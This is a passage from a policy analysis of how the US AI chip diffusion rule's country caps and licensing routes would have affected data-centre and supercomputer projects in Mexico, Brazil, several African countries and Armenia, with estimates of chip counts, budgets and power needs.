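With GB300s or Rubins, Coatlicue alone would have exceeded Mexico's allocation. But the government has budgeted only about $22,600 per chip, which also has to cover the rest of the machine. Unless the budget grows, Mexico will have to buy older or cheaper chips, or fewer of them. If it spent all $326.6 million on Rubins at the price Yotta gave in India, it would get about 2,200 chips and 305 million TPP, or 39% of the allocation.

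The announced speed works out at 21.7 teraflops per processor, which also suggests a modest chip. Supercomputer rankings normally use 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, and an A100 can reach 19.5 teraflops in that format. Microsoft's Eagle, which ranked fifth in the world in 2025, reached 561 petaflops with 14,400 H100s. If the Mexican figure is also a 64-bit speed, Coatlicue would be only a little over half as fast as Eagle with about the same number of processors. Its designers may have been cautious or had an older chip in mind.

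Even the A100 version would have been 2.7 times the annual limit for the low-volume exemption, so the Mexican government would have needed an ordinary licence or validated status. The licence would have been hard to get only if private data centres had already taken most of Mexico's allocation.

Mexico did not yet need a licence. The government originally planned to start building the Coatlicue supercomputer in January 2026 and finish in 24 months. It did not announce a site until 5 June, when officials also set up a technical committee to oversee the machine, according to Secihti's *Instalación del Comité de Supercomputadora Coatlicue impulsa soberanía tecnológica* (2026). The site is the Zacatenco campus of the National Polytechnic Institute in Mexico City. Radio Red's *Arranca proyecto de la supercomputadora “Coatlicue”* (2026) then reported that construction would start in August and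 finish about two years later.

*Coatlicue ya tiene casa* (Vazquez, 2026) reports that in October the government was still studying the soil and applying for permits. Officials had agreed to work with the state electricity company and the grid operator on the machine's power supply. Intel had expressed interest in the project soon after the announcement, and the chip company AMD has signed an agreement with the science ministry that mentions Coatlicue but concerns training and research. Neither is an order, so Coatlicue counts here as announced demand with a public budget.

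If construction takes two years from late 2026, most of the chips may not arrive until 2028, after the last year for which BIS had set a cap. The delay came from choosing and preparing a site in Mexico City. No American restriction contributed to it, since the cap had ended six months before the Mexican government announced the project.

Since March 2026, Mexican officials have processed weather and climate data on MareNostrum 5, a supercomputer in Barcelona, according to El Economista's *La supercomputadora Coatlicue estará en la unidad Zacatenco del IPN* (2026). They plan to move this work to Coatlicue later. Researchers at the Mexican centre in Barcelona are also developing a way to detect fake invoices for the tax authority. Spain was in Tier 1, so the diffusion rule would have allowed this arrangement without using any of Mexico's allocation. The arrangement suits weather forecasting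 better than work with confidential tax records, which a government may prefer to keep in the country.

### Brazil's public plan

Brazil's government presented a national AI plan in July 2024, with a budget of about R$23 billion (roughly $4 billion) over four years. One of its aims was to build one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers.

A target place in a ranking is not an order for chips, but it gives some idea of scale. Eagle held fifth place in 2025 with chips totalling 228 million TPP, so a Brazilian copy would have used 29% of the country allocation. Reaching fifth place in 2027 would probably take more, because the ranking gets more competitive every year. A machine with three times Eagle's TPP would still have fitted within the allocation, but it would have left only 13% for other Brazilian buyers.

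Like Mexico, Brazil would have needed a licence, since 228 million TPP is more than eight times the annual exemption. Both governments would have stayed under the cap, but they would still have had to apply to Washington and wait for an answer, which weakens the claim that public buyers would never have noticed the rule.

### TikTok's data centre in Ceará

The largest data centre under construction in Brazil is for ByteDance, TikTok's parent. Omnia, a data-centre company owned by the Brazilian investment firm Patria, is building it at Pecém, a port in the northeastern state of Ceará. The Next Web's *Omnia and Casa dos Ventos sign $2bn power deal* describes a 200-megawatt campus, ByteDance's first in Latin America.

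This plan is the furthest along of the large Brazilian ones. Construction started in January 2026. In May, Omnia signed a 20-year, $2 billion electricity contract with the wind-power company Casa dos Ventos (Reuters, *Brazil's Omnia, Casa dos Ventos sign $2 billion energy deal*, 2026). The contract also gives Omnia a stake in the wind farms. The target for first operations is the third quarter of 2027, according to *Omnia Signs $2bn Wind Deal with Casa dos Ventos* (Oladimeji, 2026).

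Reuters puts the total investment, which covers much more than the first campus, at R$200 billion, or just under $40 billion. According to TechRound, R$108 billion of it is for equipment up to 2035. For the 200-megawatt campus, New Energy Events' *TikTok, Omnia, and Casa dos Ventos to invest US$9.8 billion* reports that ByteDance will spend $7 billion to $8 billion on computing equipment and Omnia will spend $2 billion on the building and its infrastructure.

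If GB300s filled the campus, they would total about 4,600 million TPP, nearly six times one country's allocation. But ByteDance is buying the equipment itself, and the older controls on Chinese-owned companies applied to it in Brazil as they did in Malaysia. A cap of any size would therefore not have directly changed what it could install.

ByteDance may not need many AI chips in Ceará, because storing and delivering videos takes mostly ordinary servers. But its equipment budget comes to $35 million to $40 million per megawatt. That is more than the roughly $29 million per megawatt implied by SemiAnalysis's estimate for a GB300 cluster, and far more than ordinary servers typically cost. The budget may include several years of replacements, or AI chips that ByteDance can buy from Chinese manufacturers.

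Brazil's allocation would have mattered if ByteDance had rented American chips from a cloud company without validated status, as it could have done in Malaysia. GB300s using about a sixth of the Ceará campus's power would have filled the allocation. But under the reported financing, ByteDance is paying for the equipment.

Local opposition has been a more immediate risk to the project. In December 2025, Funai, Brazil's agency for Indigenous peoples, asked the state environmental authority to suspend the installation licence over a lack of consultation with Indigenous communities, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Brazil* (2025). The centre's *Brazil* (2026) reports that the campus has also drawn criticism for its water use in a drought-prone area. Omnia began construction anyway and plans to use a closed cooling system that reuses water.

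### Scala AI City and the campuses without tenants

The biggest Brazilian proposal is Scala AI City, in Eldorado do Sul in the country's far south. Early reports put its eventual capacity at 4.75 gigawatts and its cost at more than $90 billion. According to Queiroz (2026), in *Scala pode elevar em quase 50% consumo de energia do RS*, the energy ministry uses a figure of 1.8 gigawatts by 2033, with a possible expansion to 5 gigawatts that will need further studies.

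The project moved closer to getting electricity in September 2026, when the electricity regulator, Aneel, authorised Scala Data Centers to connect it directly to the national high-voltage grid through a substation that the company has yet to build. But the authorisation does not provide a power supply, and the government's energy planning agency is still studying how to reinforce the region's transmission lines.

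If it ran continuously at 1.8 gigawatts, the campus would use 15.8 terawatt-hours a year, nearly half of what the state of Rio Grande do Sul uses now. The planning agency has not fully included such data centres in some of its forecasts, because it does not know when developers will build them or how much power they will contract. The agency's officials would have to supply the electricity, and their caution is a good reason to treat the 1.8 gigawatts as only a possibility.

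Scala has found a telecommunications company to provide the site's first network connection, according to Telecompaper's *Eletronet named inaugural connectivity provider for Scala AI City*. It has not announced a tenant for the computing halls. Without one, probably nobody has committed to buying chips for the campus.

| Project | Power | Money | Tenant | Likely owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
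| ByteDance campus, Ceará (200 MW) | 20-year contract | $7–8 billion from ByteDance, $2 billion from Omnia | ByteDance | ByteDance |
| Scala AI City (1.8 GW by 2033) | Grid access authorised, reinforcements under study | More than $90 billion proposed | None announced | Tenants |
| Jundiaí, São Paulo state (up to 288 MW) | New authorisation from the regulator | Some early investment | None known | Unknown |
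| Rio AI City | Not stated with the June 2026 investment | $550 million announced by Elea | None named with the investment | Tenants |

Megawatts in planning documents can be a poor guide to AI capacity. The energy ministry's plans listed 288 megawatts for the Jundiaí project, but Queiroz (2026), in *Projeto de 288 MW coloca Jundiaí no radar da infraestrutura*, found no public document that named a customer or confirmed that the site would be for AI. For Rio AI City, EFE's *Elea invertirá 550 millones de dólares* (2026) reports an ambition to make Rio the world's tenth-largest data-centre hub by 2032. Elea is a landlord, so much of its money will presumably go on buildings and power equipment.

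A small part of any of these campuses would be enough to reach the cap. Rubin chips using 14 megawatts, less than 1% of the capacity Scala plans for 2033, would fill the country allocation. A Brazilian cloud company without validated status could have used up that allocation by renting one modest hall at Scala in 2027.

A hyperscaler could have rented the same hall without using any of the allocation. The American investment firm DigitalBridge founded Scala, and if BIS had therefore treated Scala as an American company, it could have applied for universal validated status. However, the 7% limit would have been very restrictive for a landlord with few chips elsewhere. Scala could also have sought national validated status in Brazil.

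Timing makes the cap less relevant to Scala than the size of the campus suggests. In September 2026, the campus had only just received permission to connect to the grid, and the rule's last limits would end 15 months later. Much of the planned computing power would arrive years later.

São Paulo is a more likely place for Brazil to have reached its cap. *Capacidade de data centers em São Paulo cresce 91% em um ano* (Elias, 2026) cites the property consultancy Cushman & Wakefield for the finding that data-centre capacity there grew by 91% in a year. These data centres serve an existing market and do not have to wait for a new substation in the far south. The growth rate does not show how many of the new servers contain AI chips, or how many belong to American cloud companies. But companies without validated status would have needed only 34 megawatts of GB300s to fill the allocation, and a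 market growing this fast could plausibly reach that.

### Brazil's import taxes

Brazilian buyers had to pay an import duty, which neither Mexico nor the diffusion rule imposed. At the 16% rate used by Malagon and colleagues, a company importing $1 billion of equipment, about enough to fill the country allocation, would owe $160 million in duty. The duty would reduce the number of chips a ministry could buy on a fixed budget by 14%. Other federal taxes can raise the price further.

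The government has tried to remove these taxes through a special regime for data centres called Redata. It first created the regime by a provisional measure in September 2025 (Meira and Pillekamp, 2025, *Regime Especial de Tributação de Data Centers*). In Brazil, such measures take effect immediately but expire unless Congress approves them in time. Congress did not approve this one, and the regime lapsed in early 2026.

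The lower house passed a replacement bill on 25 February. It suspends import duty and several other federal taxes on data-centre equipment for five years, and makes the relief permanent if the equipment's owner meets certain conditions, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Brazil Lower House Approves Bill on Tax Incentive for Data Processing Centers* (2026). One condition is that companies reserve at least 10% of their processing capacity for the Brazilian market. BIS had reserved no part of the country allocation for local users, so on this point the bill would have protected them better than the American rule.

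The bill then waited in the Senate for six months, despite lobbying by the electronics industry (Canal Solar). The Senate passed it on 1 September. BMA's *Redata* (2026) explains that the final wording allows "renewable or low-emission" energy, which may let data centres run on natural gas. The bill became law on 15 September (Senado Federal, 2026).

This uncertainty gave companies a reason to wait. A buyer who imported $100 million of equipment in April 2026 could have owed $16 million in duty that a buyer in October might avoid. In *PL 278/26 seeks to reinstitute Redata*, the law firm Machado Meyer listed importing equipment sooner and concentrating investment in 2026 among the steps companies could take once they had the relief. In August, business groups and their allies in Congress argued in Frentes Parlamentares' *Uma decisão estratégica que o Brasil não pode mais adiar* (2026) that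 the law would bring billions of reais of investment. They had an interest in saying so, because many of their members would pay less tax.

There is some evidence that they exaggerated. São Paulo's capacity nearly doubled in a year even though the tax relief was missing for more than half of that year, but developers may have committed to many of those buildings earlier. ByteDance's project also went ahead without waiting for the new law. But its site is in an export processing zone, where Brazil already offers companies separate tax relief, so the duty probably mattered less there than it would have for a start-up in São Paulo importing a few racks.

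## Cassava's African network and Kenya's geothermal data centre

African buyers have ordered far fewer chips than their countries' allocations would have allowed. The best-known order, 12,000 Nvidia chips for the telecommunications and data-centre group Cassava Technologies, would have fitted within one country's allocation, and Cassava plans to spread it over five. But spreading the order would not have kept Cassava within the low-volume exemption, which gave each owner a single annual allowance for all the countries it worked in. Kenya's planned geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria was large enough to exceed the country's allocation, but it stalled over payment guarantees and electricity while no cap was in force.

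### How many chips Africa had

According to Shazhaev, Nvidia estimated that Africa had roughly 80 Nvidia GPUs before Cassava began building. Shazhaev cites no Nvidia document for this figure and gives no date or chip type, so it is hard to tell what Nvidia counted.

The estimate of 80 cannot include every Nvidia GPU, since the company also sells them for gaming computers. ITWeb Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025) reports a survey by Zindi, a network of 11,000 African data scientists, in which 1% of members had access to GPUs on their own premises. That would be about 110 people, which also suggests that 80 is too low, although some may have shared a machine or used a gaming card. Nvidia may have meant only recent data-centre chips.

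Figures like this can change meaning as people repeat them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) says in its summary that the United States and China host nearly half of the world's most advanced AI chips, but says in its main text that they host nearly half of the cloud regions that offer GPUs. These claims are very different because a cloud region can contain a handful of chips or tens of thousands.

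Even if the estimate were 100 times too low, Africa would have had 8,000 chips. If all of them were H100s, they would total 127 million TPP, or 16% of the country allocation that BIS would have licensed for one country.

Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) puts Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 0.6%. A 2025 industry report, cited in allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026), estimated that East Africa's operating data centres drew 30 megawatts in total. Filling Kenya's allocation with GB300s would have taken 34 megawatts, so operators could have replaced every server in East Africa with GB300s without using up Kenya's allocation.

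### Cassava's order

Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean telecommunications entrepreneur Strive Masiyiwa, runs data centres and a fibre network across Africa. In March 2025, two months after BIS published the diffusion rule, Cassava announced that it would install Nvidia computers in South Africa by June and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Business Quest carried the announcement.

Cassava might spend up to $720 million on the project, according to TechCentral. Its chief executive, Hardy Pemhiwa, said that Cassava had to put in its own capital before it could expect others to invest. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* instead describes the project as Nvidia's first direct infrastructure investment on the continent. Pemhiwa was better placed to know who was paying, though his remark doesn't show how much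 of the money Cassava borrowed. For 12,000 chips, $720 million comes to $60,000 per chip, a figure that presumably also covers servers, networks and building work.

Accounts of the number of chips also differ. Masiyiwa said in November 2025 that Cassava had already bought 12,000 and was installing them near Cape Town, and that work on Egypt would start soon, followed by the other three countries. ITWeb Brainstorm expected the Cape Town site to have 3,000. Intelligent CIO Africa reports that the first 3,000 reached South Africa from June 2025 and that another 12,000 would follow elsewhere over three to four years, for a total of 15,000. Masiyiwa's figure of 12,000 is firsthand, and Shazhaev gives the same number.

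Progress after that seems to have been slow. In March 2026, Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* still described the company as deploying in South Africa and planning to expand to the other four countries. By October, the company was offering customers Nvidia's Nemotron models on locally hosted machines, according to its *Cassava Artificial Intelligence (AI) deploys NVIDIA Nemotron to accelerate agentic AI adoption*, so at least some of its chips were probably working. The best estimate for late 2026 is therefore up to 3,000 installed chips, all in South Africa. The other 9,000 count as ordered because Masiyiwa said Cassava had paid for them.

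Cassava has not said publicly which chips it bought. The next table gives the results for three types on sale in 2025, assuming 3,000 chips in South Africa and the rest split equally among the other countries, at 2,250 each.

| If all the chips were | South Africa (share of allocation) | Each of the other four | All 12,000 in one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s | 47 million TPP (6%) | 36 million (5%) | 190 million (24%) |
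| B200s | 108 million (14%) | 81 million (10%) | 432 million (55%) |
| GB300s | 180 million (23%) | 135 million (17%) | 720 million (91%) |

If Cassava buys 15,000 chips, each of the other countries would get 3,000, the same as South Africa. Each country would have used less than a quarter of its allocation. Even if Cassava had built four sites of that size in South Africa with GB300s, the country would still have had room under its cap for other buyers.

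Microsoft's expansion in South Africa would not have used any of the country's remaining chip allocation. The company announced a further $329 million for its data centres there in April 2026, and as a universal validated end user it could have imported its chips outside that allocation.

### One allowance for five countries

The low-volume exemption would have been much tighter for Cassava. The allowance did not grow with the number of countries a company operated in, and separate subsidiaries in Nairobi, Lagos and Cairo would have shared it.

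| Chip | One owner's limit per year | Average per country, if split five ways | Limit for 2025–2027 | Share of Cassava's 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,699 | 339 | 5,097 | 42% |
| B200 | 747 | 149 | 2,241 | 19% |
| GB300 | 448 | 89 | 1,344 | 11% |

Five unrelated companies, one in each country, could have imported the same 12,000 H100s in two calendar years without a licence. Cassava would have needed licences for more than half of them, even after using its full allowance in all three years. This difference came entirely from having one owner, as the chips, the countries and presumably the risk of diversion would have been the same.

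The exemption allowed an operator with sites in several countries no more chips than a company with a single site. This was awkward for Africa, which has many small markets. In a country with few customers, an AI cloud may be profitable only if its operator can share engineers, software and purchasing with sites in other countries.

Cassava could still have applied for ordinary licences, but its five allocations would have required at least five decisions. Each application needed a firm order, so Cassava would have had to decide how to divide its chips before it knew where customers would appear. To move idle chips from Cape Town to Nairobi later, it would probably have had to fit them into that year's allowance or get another licence.

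With one-year licences, a network that took three or four years to build would have needed extensions or repeated applications. That would have meant more time and paperwork, but the company was nowhere near a country cap.

The first site might have escaped the caps. Exporters had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS allowed shipments already on their way by that date to arrive under the old rules until 16 June. Those rules did not require a licence for South Africa. If suppliers had sent Cassava's first 3,000 chips in time, the exemption's limit would have affected only the later ones.

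Unlike the other four countries, Egypt belongs to Country Group D:4, so exporters needed a licence to ship advanced AI chips there before 2025 and need one again now. American licensing could therefore have slowed Cassava's second site even after the diffusion rule was gone. Neither Cassava nor American officials have publicly given that as a reason for the slow expansion, and exporters did not need such a licence for the sites in Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

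### Where Cassava's parent has its headquarters

The routes open to Cassava also depended on the headquarters of its ultimate parent. The company calls itself "a global technology leader of African heritage", which does not establish where that headquarters is.

| Ultimate parent's headquarters | Low-volume exemption | Ordinary licence | Validated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, such as Britain | One allowance, though chips run by a separate organisation could count against that organisation's | Presumption of approval, perhaps even after the allocation was full | National or universal |
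| Tier 2, such as South Africa or Mauritius | One allowance for all five countries | Presumption of approval until the allocation was full | National |
| Tier 3, such as Zimbabwe | None | Presumption of denial | None |

Masiyiwa's nationality would not have affected Cassava's access to chips. However, the company would have lost every route to them if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in Zimbabwe, which is under an American arms embargo. The older controls on companies with a Tier 3 parent stayed in force after May 2025, so the fact that Cassava received chips is a fairly good sign that its parent is headquartered elsewhere.

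Cassava's British headquarters would have helped it little. Under the 25% limit for universal validated end users, it could have put 12,000 chips in Africa only if it had another 36,000 of the same kind in places like Britain or Japan. The rule suited hyperscalers expanding into Africa but was nearly useless to a company that wanted most of its computers there.

National validated status would have solved the problem whether Cassava's headquarters was in a Tier 1 or a Tier 2 country. Once vetted, Cassava could have put its entire order in one country and used at most 14% of its 2027 allowance there. It planned to spend $720 million, so it could probably have afforded the security work, but it would have had to finish the vetting before relying on this route.

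### Who could pay for Cassava's chips

According to Zindi's survey of African data scientists, only 4% of its members can afford to rent cloud GPUs. They can pay about $1,000 a month, which buys two hours a day on A100s, a chip two generations old. Another 95% use laptops without GPUs or Google's Colab service.

Sarah Rees, whose company Signwl tracks cloud prices, told a reporter that renting an H100 chip in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, against a global average of $7.32. A monthly budget of $1,000 would therefore cover about 74 hours in Africa, or 137 at the average price.

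Rees attributed the gap to limited supply and high energy costs, but energy can explain only a small part of it. An H100 with its share of servers and cooling uses about 1.8 kilowatts, so even at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity would cost less than 50 cents an hour, while the gap is more than $6. The shortage of machines and the cost of financing them are more likely explanations.

If scarcity keeps the price up, a new supplier could bring it down. A few months' wait for licences could then have mattered to African users, even though Cassava would eventually have got its chips. The size of that effect is unknown because Cassava had not announced its prices by late 2025.

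### The plan for Olkaria

Kenya's project was much larger. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, announced a $1 billion data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field in the Rift Valley. G42 would lead construction, and the site would run Microsoft's Azure cloud for customers across East Africa. Tom's Hardware reports that the first phase was to open by 2026 with 100 megawatts of capacity, and that the long-term goal was 1 gigawatt.

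Two months earlier, G42 and the Kenyan company EcoCloud had signed a related agreement for a 1-gigawatt geothermal data centre, with Ruto present, according to Kenya's The Star (2025).

The Olkaria project was in trouble by the middle of 2025. Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026) quotes unnamed officials who said that the technology ministry had asked the Treasury to release funding, and that the Treasury did not approve the request. At a meeting with Microsoft executives in August 2025, it became clear that the data centre, where construction had not begun, would miss its May 2026 opening date.

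Talks continued into 2026 but broke down over payment. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reported on 11 May that Microsoft and G42 had asked the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of computing capacity every year. The government would not guarantee as much as the companies wanted.

Officials denied that the project was dead. John Tanui, principal secretary at the information ministry, said it still needed "some structuring", and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said Ruto had not called it off. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) lists a smaller version and a separate 60-megawatt facility with EcoCloud among the possible outcomes. But Africa Confidential described the project as suspended in August. In September, Microsoft appointed Angela Nganga, a specialist in government relations, to lead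 its East African business. *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) describes Olkaria as the company's most stalled African project. The appointment may mean that Microsoft still hopes for an agreement.

### Electricity or guarantees?

Ruto has blamed a lack of electricity. He told an audience in Doha in November 2025 that one data centre needed 1,000 megawatts and that Kenya would have to shut down half the country to run it. He said much the same in April 2026, when The Star (2026) reported his call to raise Kenya's generating capacity to 10,000 megawatts.

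His figure is for the project at its final size. Kamau (2025) pointed out in *Ruto's claim on data centre power consumption untrue* that the first phase needed a tenth as much power. Kenya's demand reached a record 2,444 megawatts in January 2026, according to the state power producer KenGen. The following table compares that peak with the plans and shows how many country allocations each amount of power could run if AI chips used all of it.

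| Plan | Power | Share of Kenya's record peak | Allocations, with H100s | Allocations, with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoCloud facility | 60 MW | 2.5% | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Olkaria, first phase | 100 MW | 4.1% | 1.1 | 2.9 |
| Olkaria, final size | 1,000 MW | 41% | 11 | 29 |

Estimates of Kenya's generating capacity range from about 3,000 megawatts, Ruto's recent figure, to the 3,840 megawatts given by Global Finance. The finished campus would have needed between a quarter and a third of that capacity, so Ruto was right that Kenya could not power it without many new power stations.

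It is less clear whether Kenya could have powered the first phase. The country appears to have at least 500 megawatts more capacity than it needs at its peak, but not every plant can run at full power when people want electricity. Ruto said the country was cutting power to some users between 5 pm and 10 pm to keep the grid stable, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*. A cloud data centre also runs during those hours, so adding 100 megawatts of constant demand would have worsened the shortage unless KenGen built new geothermal plants for it.

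Ruto also had a political reason to emphasise electricity. He was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion programme of power stations and other infrastructure, paid for partly by selling government assets, and he faces re-election in 2027.

Several sources support the account of a payment dispute. Bloomberg's sources were unnamed, but Sandy Okoth of Invest Kenya, the government's investment agency, publicly described a similar problem, saying the main obstacle was who would bear the risk. According to allAfrica, Okoth said G42 had wanted state-backed guarantees for the expansion to a gigawatt, which would have made taxpayers "de facto liability bearers" for a private investment. Semafor's report that the Treasury refused money is also consistent with this. The accounts differ on whether the guarantee covered the first phase or only the expansion, but in all of them the government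 declined to take on the financial risk.

Microsoft's request that the government promise to buy computing time also suggests that it did not expect enough private customers, since cloud companies do not usually ask for such promises. The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan businesses were too small a market to support a $1 billion facility, and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed income from projects in riskier countries.

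The government also introduced cheaper off-peak electricity for heavy users, and rules that let companies buy power directly from private producers over the state's transmission lines. Neither reform would have brought in enough customers to fill the data centre. Off-peak prices suit model training, which can pause in the evening, better than a cloud service that banks and ministries use all day.

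None of these accounts mentions American chip licences. Microsoft and G42 declined to comment, so their full reasons are not public, but after May 2025 exporters did not need a licence to ship them chips in Kenya. The project's delays continued for more than a year after the diffusion rule was dropped.

### What the cap would have done in Kenya

The rule's effect on Olkaria, had it survived, would have depended on who owned the chips. Microsoft could have used universal validated status. If the first phase were filled with GB300s, it would total about 2,300 million TPP, and Microsoft would have needed computing power equivalent to 2.1 million H100s worldwide to keep the site within 7% of its total.

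G42 could have applied for national validated status instead, which by the second quarter of 2026 would have allowed it enough chips for the whole phase. American reviewers would have closely examined the company's links with China. G42 had already agreed to end its Chinese investments and remove Chinese equipment when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it, and that agreement would have helped its application.

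The first phase would probably have held far fewer AI chips than its power supply allowed. At $10 million per megawatt of computing equipment, the building would have cost around $770 million. The remaining $230 million of the announced budget would have bought roughly 3,000 GB300s at the prices Patel and colleagues gave, or 23% of Kenya's allocation. Filling the site with GB300s would have cost Microsoft and G42 about $3 billion in computing equipment. Even if neither company had obtained validated status, the budget would have run out long before Kenya reached its cap.

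The cap might have affected the smaller alternative more, because EcoCloud is a Kenyan company and could not have used Microsoft's universal status. If EcoCloud had owned the chips in a 60-megawatt data centre without passing vetting itself, it would have used up Kenya's allocation with GB300s drawing 34 megawatts. It would also have needed about $1 billion for the chips and their servers, the amount that Microsoft and G42 were unwilling to risk in Kenya without a guarantee.

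Nxtra, a subsidiary of the telephone company Airtel Africa, has been building a 44-megawatt data centre at Tatu City, outside Nairobi, since September 2025. Semafor describes it as a site for cloud services and AI. GB300s would have to use more than three-quarters of its power to fill the country allocation, which is unlikely because the building will also hold ordinary servers for businesses and governments.

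## Kazakhstan, Armenia and the embargoed countries: buyers already under licensing

Exporters needed a US licence to ship advanced AI chips to Armenia or Kazakhstan before the diffusion rule, and they still do. Under this licensing system, the US government has approved more than twice as much computing power for each country as the rule's country allocation would have covered, though little of it is running yet. Buyers in arms-embargoed countries, which include some of the poorest in the world, have almost no chance of importing even one server under the same system.

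### CSIS's case that some countries would have gained

In October 2023, BIS extended its chip licence requirement to Central Asia, the Caucasus, Vietnam and much of the Middle East, for sales of any number of chips. A university in Almaty that wanted one server with eight H100s had to wait for American officials to approve the sale, while a university in Nairobi or São Paulo could order the same server without that approval.

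CSIS argued in early 2025 that the diffusion rule would help some Tier 2 countries, because buyers in Central Asia and parts of the Middle East would no longer need a licence for chips if they stayed within the low-volume exemption or their country's allocation.

CSIS was right about the exemption. Once BIS had corrected the drafting error that seemed to shut these countries out, a buyer in Almaty could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year with a signed certificate. But CSIS was wrong about the allocation, because chips that counted against it still needed a licence. Larger buyers could have expected approval under the rule's presumption, but they would not have known how long it would take.

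In October 2024, three months before the diffusion rule, BIS let data centres in countries under licensing apply for validated status, which allowed vetted sites to receive chips through a streamlined process. The diffusion rule split this programme into national and universal versions and added numerical limits to both. Because large data centres in these countries already had this route, the rule's clearest gain was for small buyers. Whether larger buyers would have gained depends on how many chips Washington would have licensed without the rule, and Armenia is the best test case.

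### Armenia's Firebird project

Firebird, a San Francisco company with about 25 employees in late 2025, builds data centres in emerging markets and rents out their chips. Nvidia announced the company's Armenian project in June 2025. On 20 November, Firebird (2025) said that it had received American export authorisation and would start by investing $500 million. *AI Startup Firebird Gets US Approval to Use Nvidia Chips* (2025), which quotes Bloomberg, describes a 100-megawatt facility whose first phase would be running by the second quarter of 2026.

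The site opened at Hrazdan in August 2026. The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory* lists 6,144 B200s and 15 megawatts of power. These chips total 221 million TPP, so the first phase would have used 28% of Armenia's allocation.

The second phase would have far exceeded it. During a visit to Yerevan in February 2026, Vice President JD Vance announced that the United States had approved the sale of another 41,000 GB300s. Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject* puts the whole project at $4 billion and 50,000 chips, although the two phases add up to 47,144. Firebird has since set a larger target of more than 70,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips, with 300 megawatts of capacity, by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. The last row of the table assumes that all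 the chips beyond the two licensed phases will be Rubins.

| Firebird in Armenia | Million TPP | Share of the country allocation | Share of the doubled allocation | Share of a national validated end user's 2027 allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase (6,144 B200s) | 221 | 28% | 14% | 4% |
| Second phase as licensed (41,000 GB300s) | 2,460 | 311% | 156% | 49% |
| Both phases | 2,681 | 339% | 170% | 53% |
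| Target of 70,000 chips | 5,881 | 744% | 372% | 116% |

With ordinary licences alone, Armenia would have reached its cap after about 9,500 of the 41,000 GB300s. If the Armenian government had negotiated a doubled allocation, Firebird could have had about 22,600.

National validated status would have allowed both phases, even under the lower allowance for the end of 2026. Universal status would not have helped Firebird, even though the company has its headquarters in the United States. To keep both phases within 7% of its total computing power, Firebird would have needed the equivalent of 2.4 million H100s worldwide, at least half of them in the United States.

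A company with 25 employees might have struggled to meet the security requirements for validated status. But CSIS notes that BIS strongly encouraged Tier 2 applicants to obtain assurances from their government first, and Armenia signed a memorandum with the United States on chips and AI in August 2025. The officials who approved 41,000 chips might well have approved Firebird as a validated end user too. In that case, the rule would have required extra time and paperwork from the company, but the cap would not have limited the project until it grew beyond its second phase.

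Some of the later plans are doubtful. The Next Web reports that a second Armenian site is planned to hold 75,000 Rubin chips, more than Firebird's target for the entire country, and use 125 megawatts. At Nvidia's ratio of 2.5 kilowatts per chip, 125 megawatts would run only 50,000. Even that many would total 7,000 million TPP, nearly nine times one country's allocation.

### Who pays for Firebird, and who will use it

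Firebird raised debt and equity for the first phase, according to Commersant's *AI Startup Firebird Gets US Approval to Use Nvidia Chips*. Its backers include Noubar Afeyan, a co-founder of the drug company Moderna, but in November 2025 Firebird's chief executive would not name the other investors. The American AI cloud company CoreWeave invested in 2026, and Nvidia has said it intends to invest too. Nvidia would then be helping Firebird buy Nvidia chips, an arrangement that critics of Nvidia's other deals have called circular.

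Telecompaper's *Firebird raises investment estimate for 2nd phase of Armenia AI project* reports that by September 2026 Firebird expected to spend $7 billion to $8 billion on the second phase, which now involves 45,000 chips. That is $156,000 to $178,000 per chip, about twice what the February figures imply. The February announcement mentions only GB300s, but the new figure is close to what Yotta expects to pay for each Rubin in India, so Firebird may be planning to use some Rubins, or may be including more construction in its estimate. If all 45,000 chips were Rubins, the second phase alone would exceed a validated company's limit for 2027.

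Electricity could also become a problem. Armenia generates roughly 9 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 1 gigawatt. The first phase needs about 1.5% of that average, and the 41,000 GB300s would need another 107 megawatts, or around 10%. At 300 megawatts, Firebird would use nearly 30% of the country's present generation, equivalent to most of the output of its only nuclear power station. Firebird looks for countries with nuclear, hydroelectric or solar power, and Armenia's reactor helped attract it.

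Most of the computing power will go to foreign customers. Firebird has reserved 20% of the capacity for local users, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Its first named customer is Perplexity, an American AI search company. A fifth of both phases would be 536 million TPP, about two-thirds of Armenia's allocation, so the whole local share would have fit under the cap if foreign customers had not used up the allocation first. The Next Web doubts that Perplexity alone justifies 300 megawatts in the Caucasus. Until Firebird names more customers, its larger targets are weak evidence of demand.

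### Kazakhstan's chips and Kazakhstan's promises

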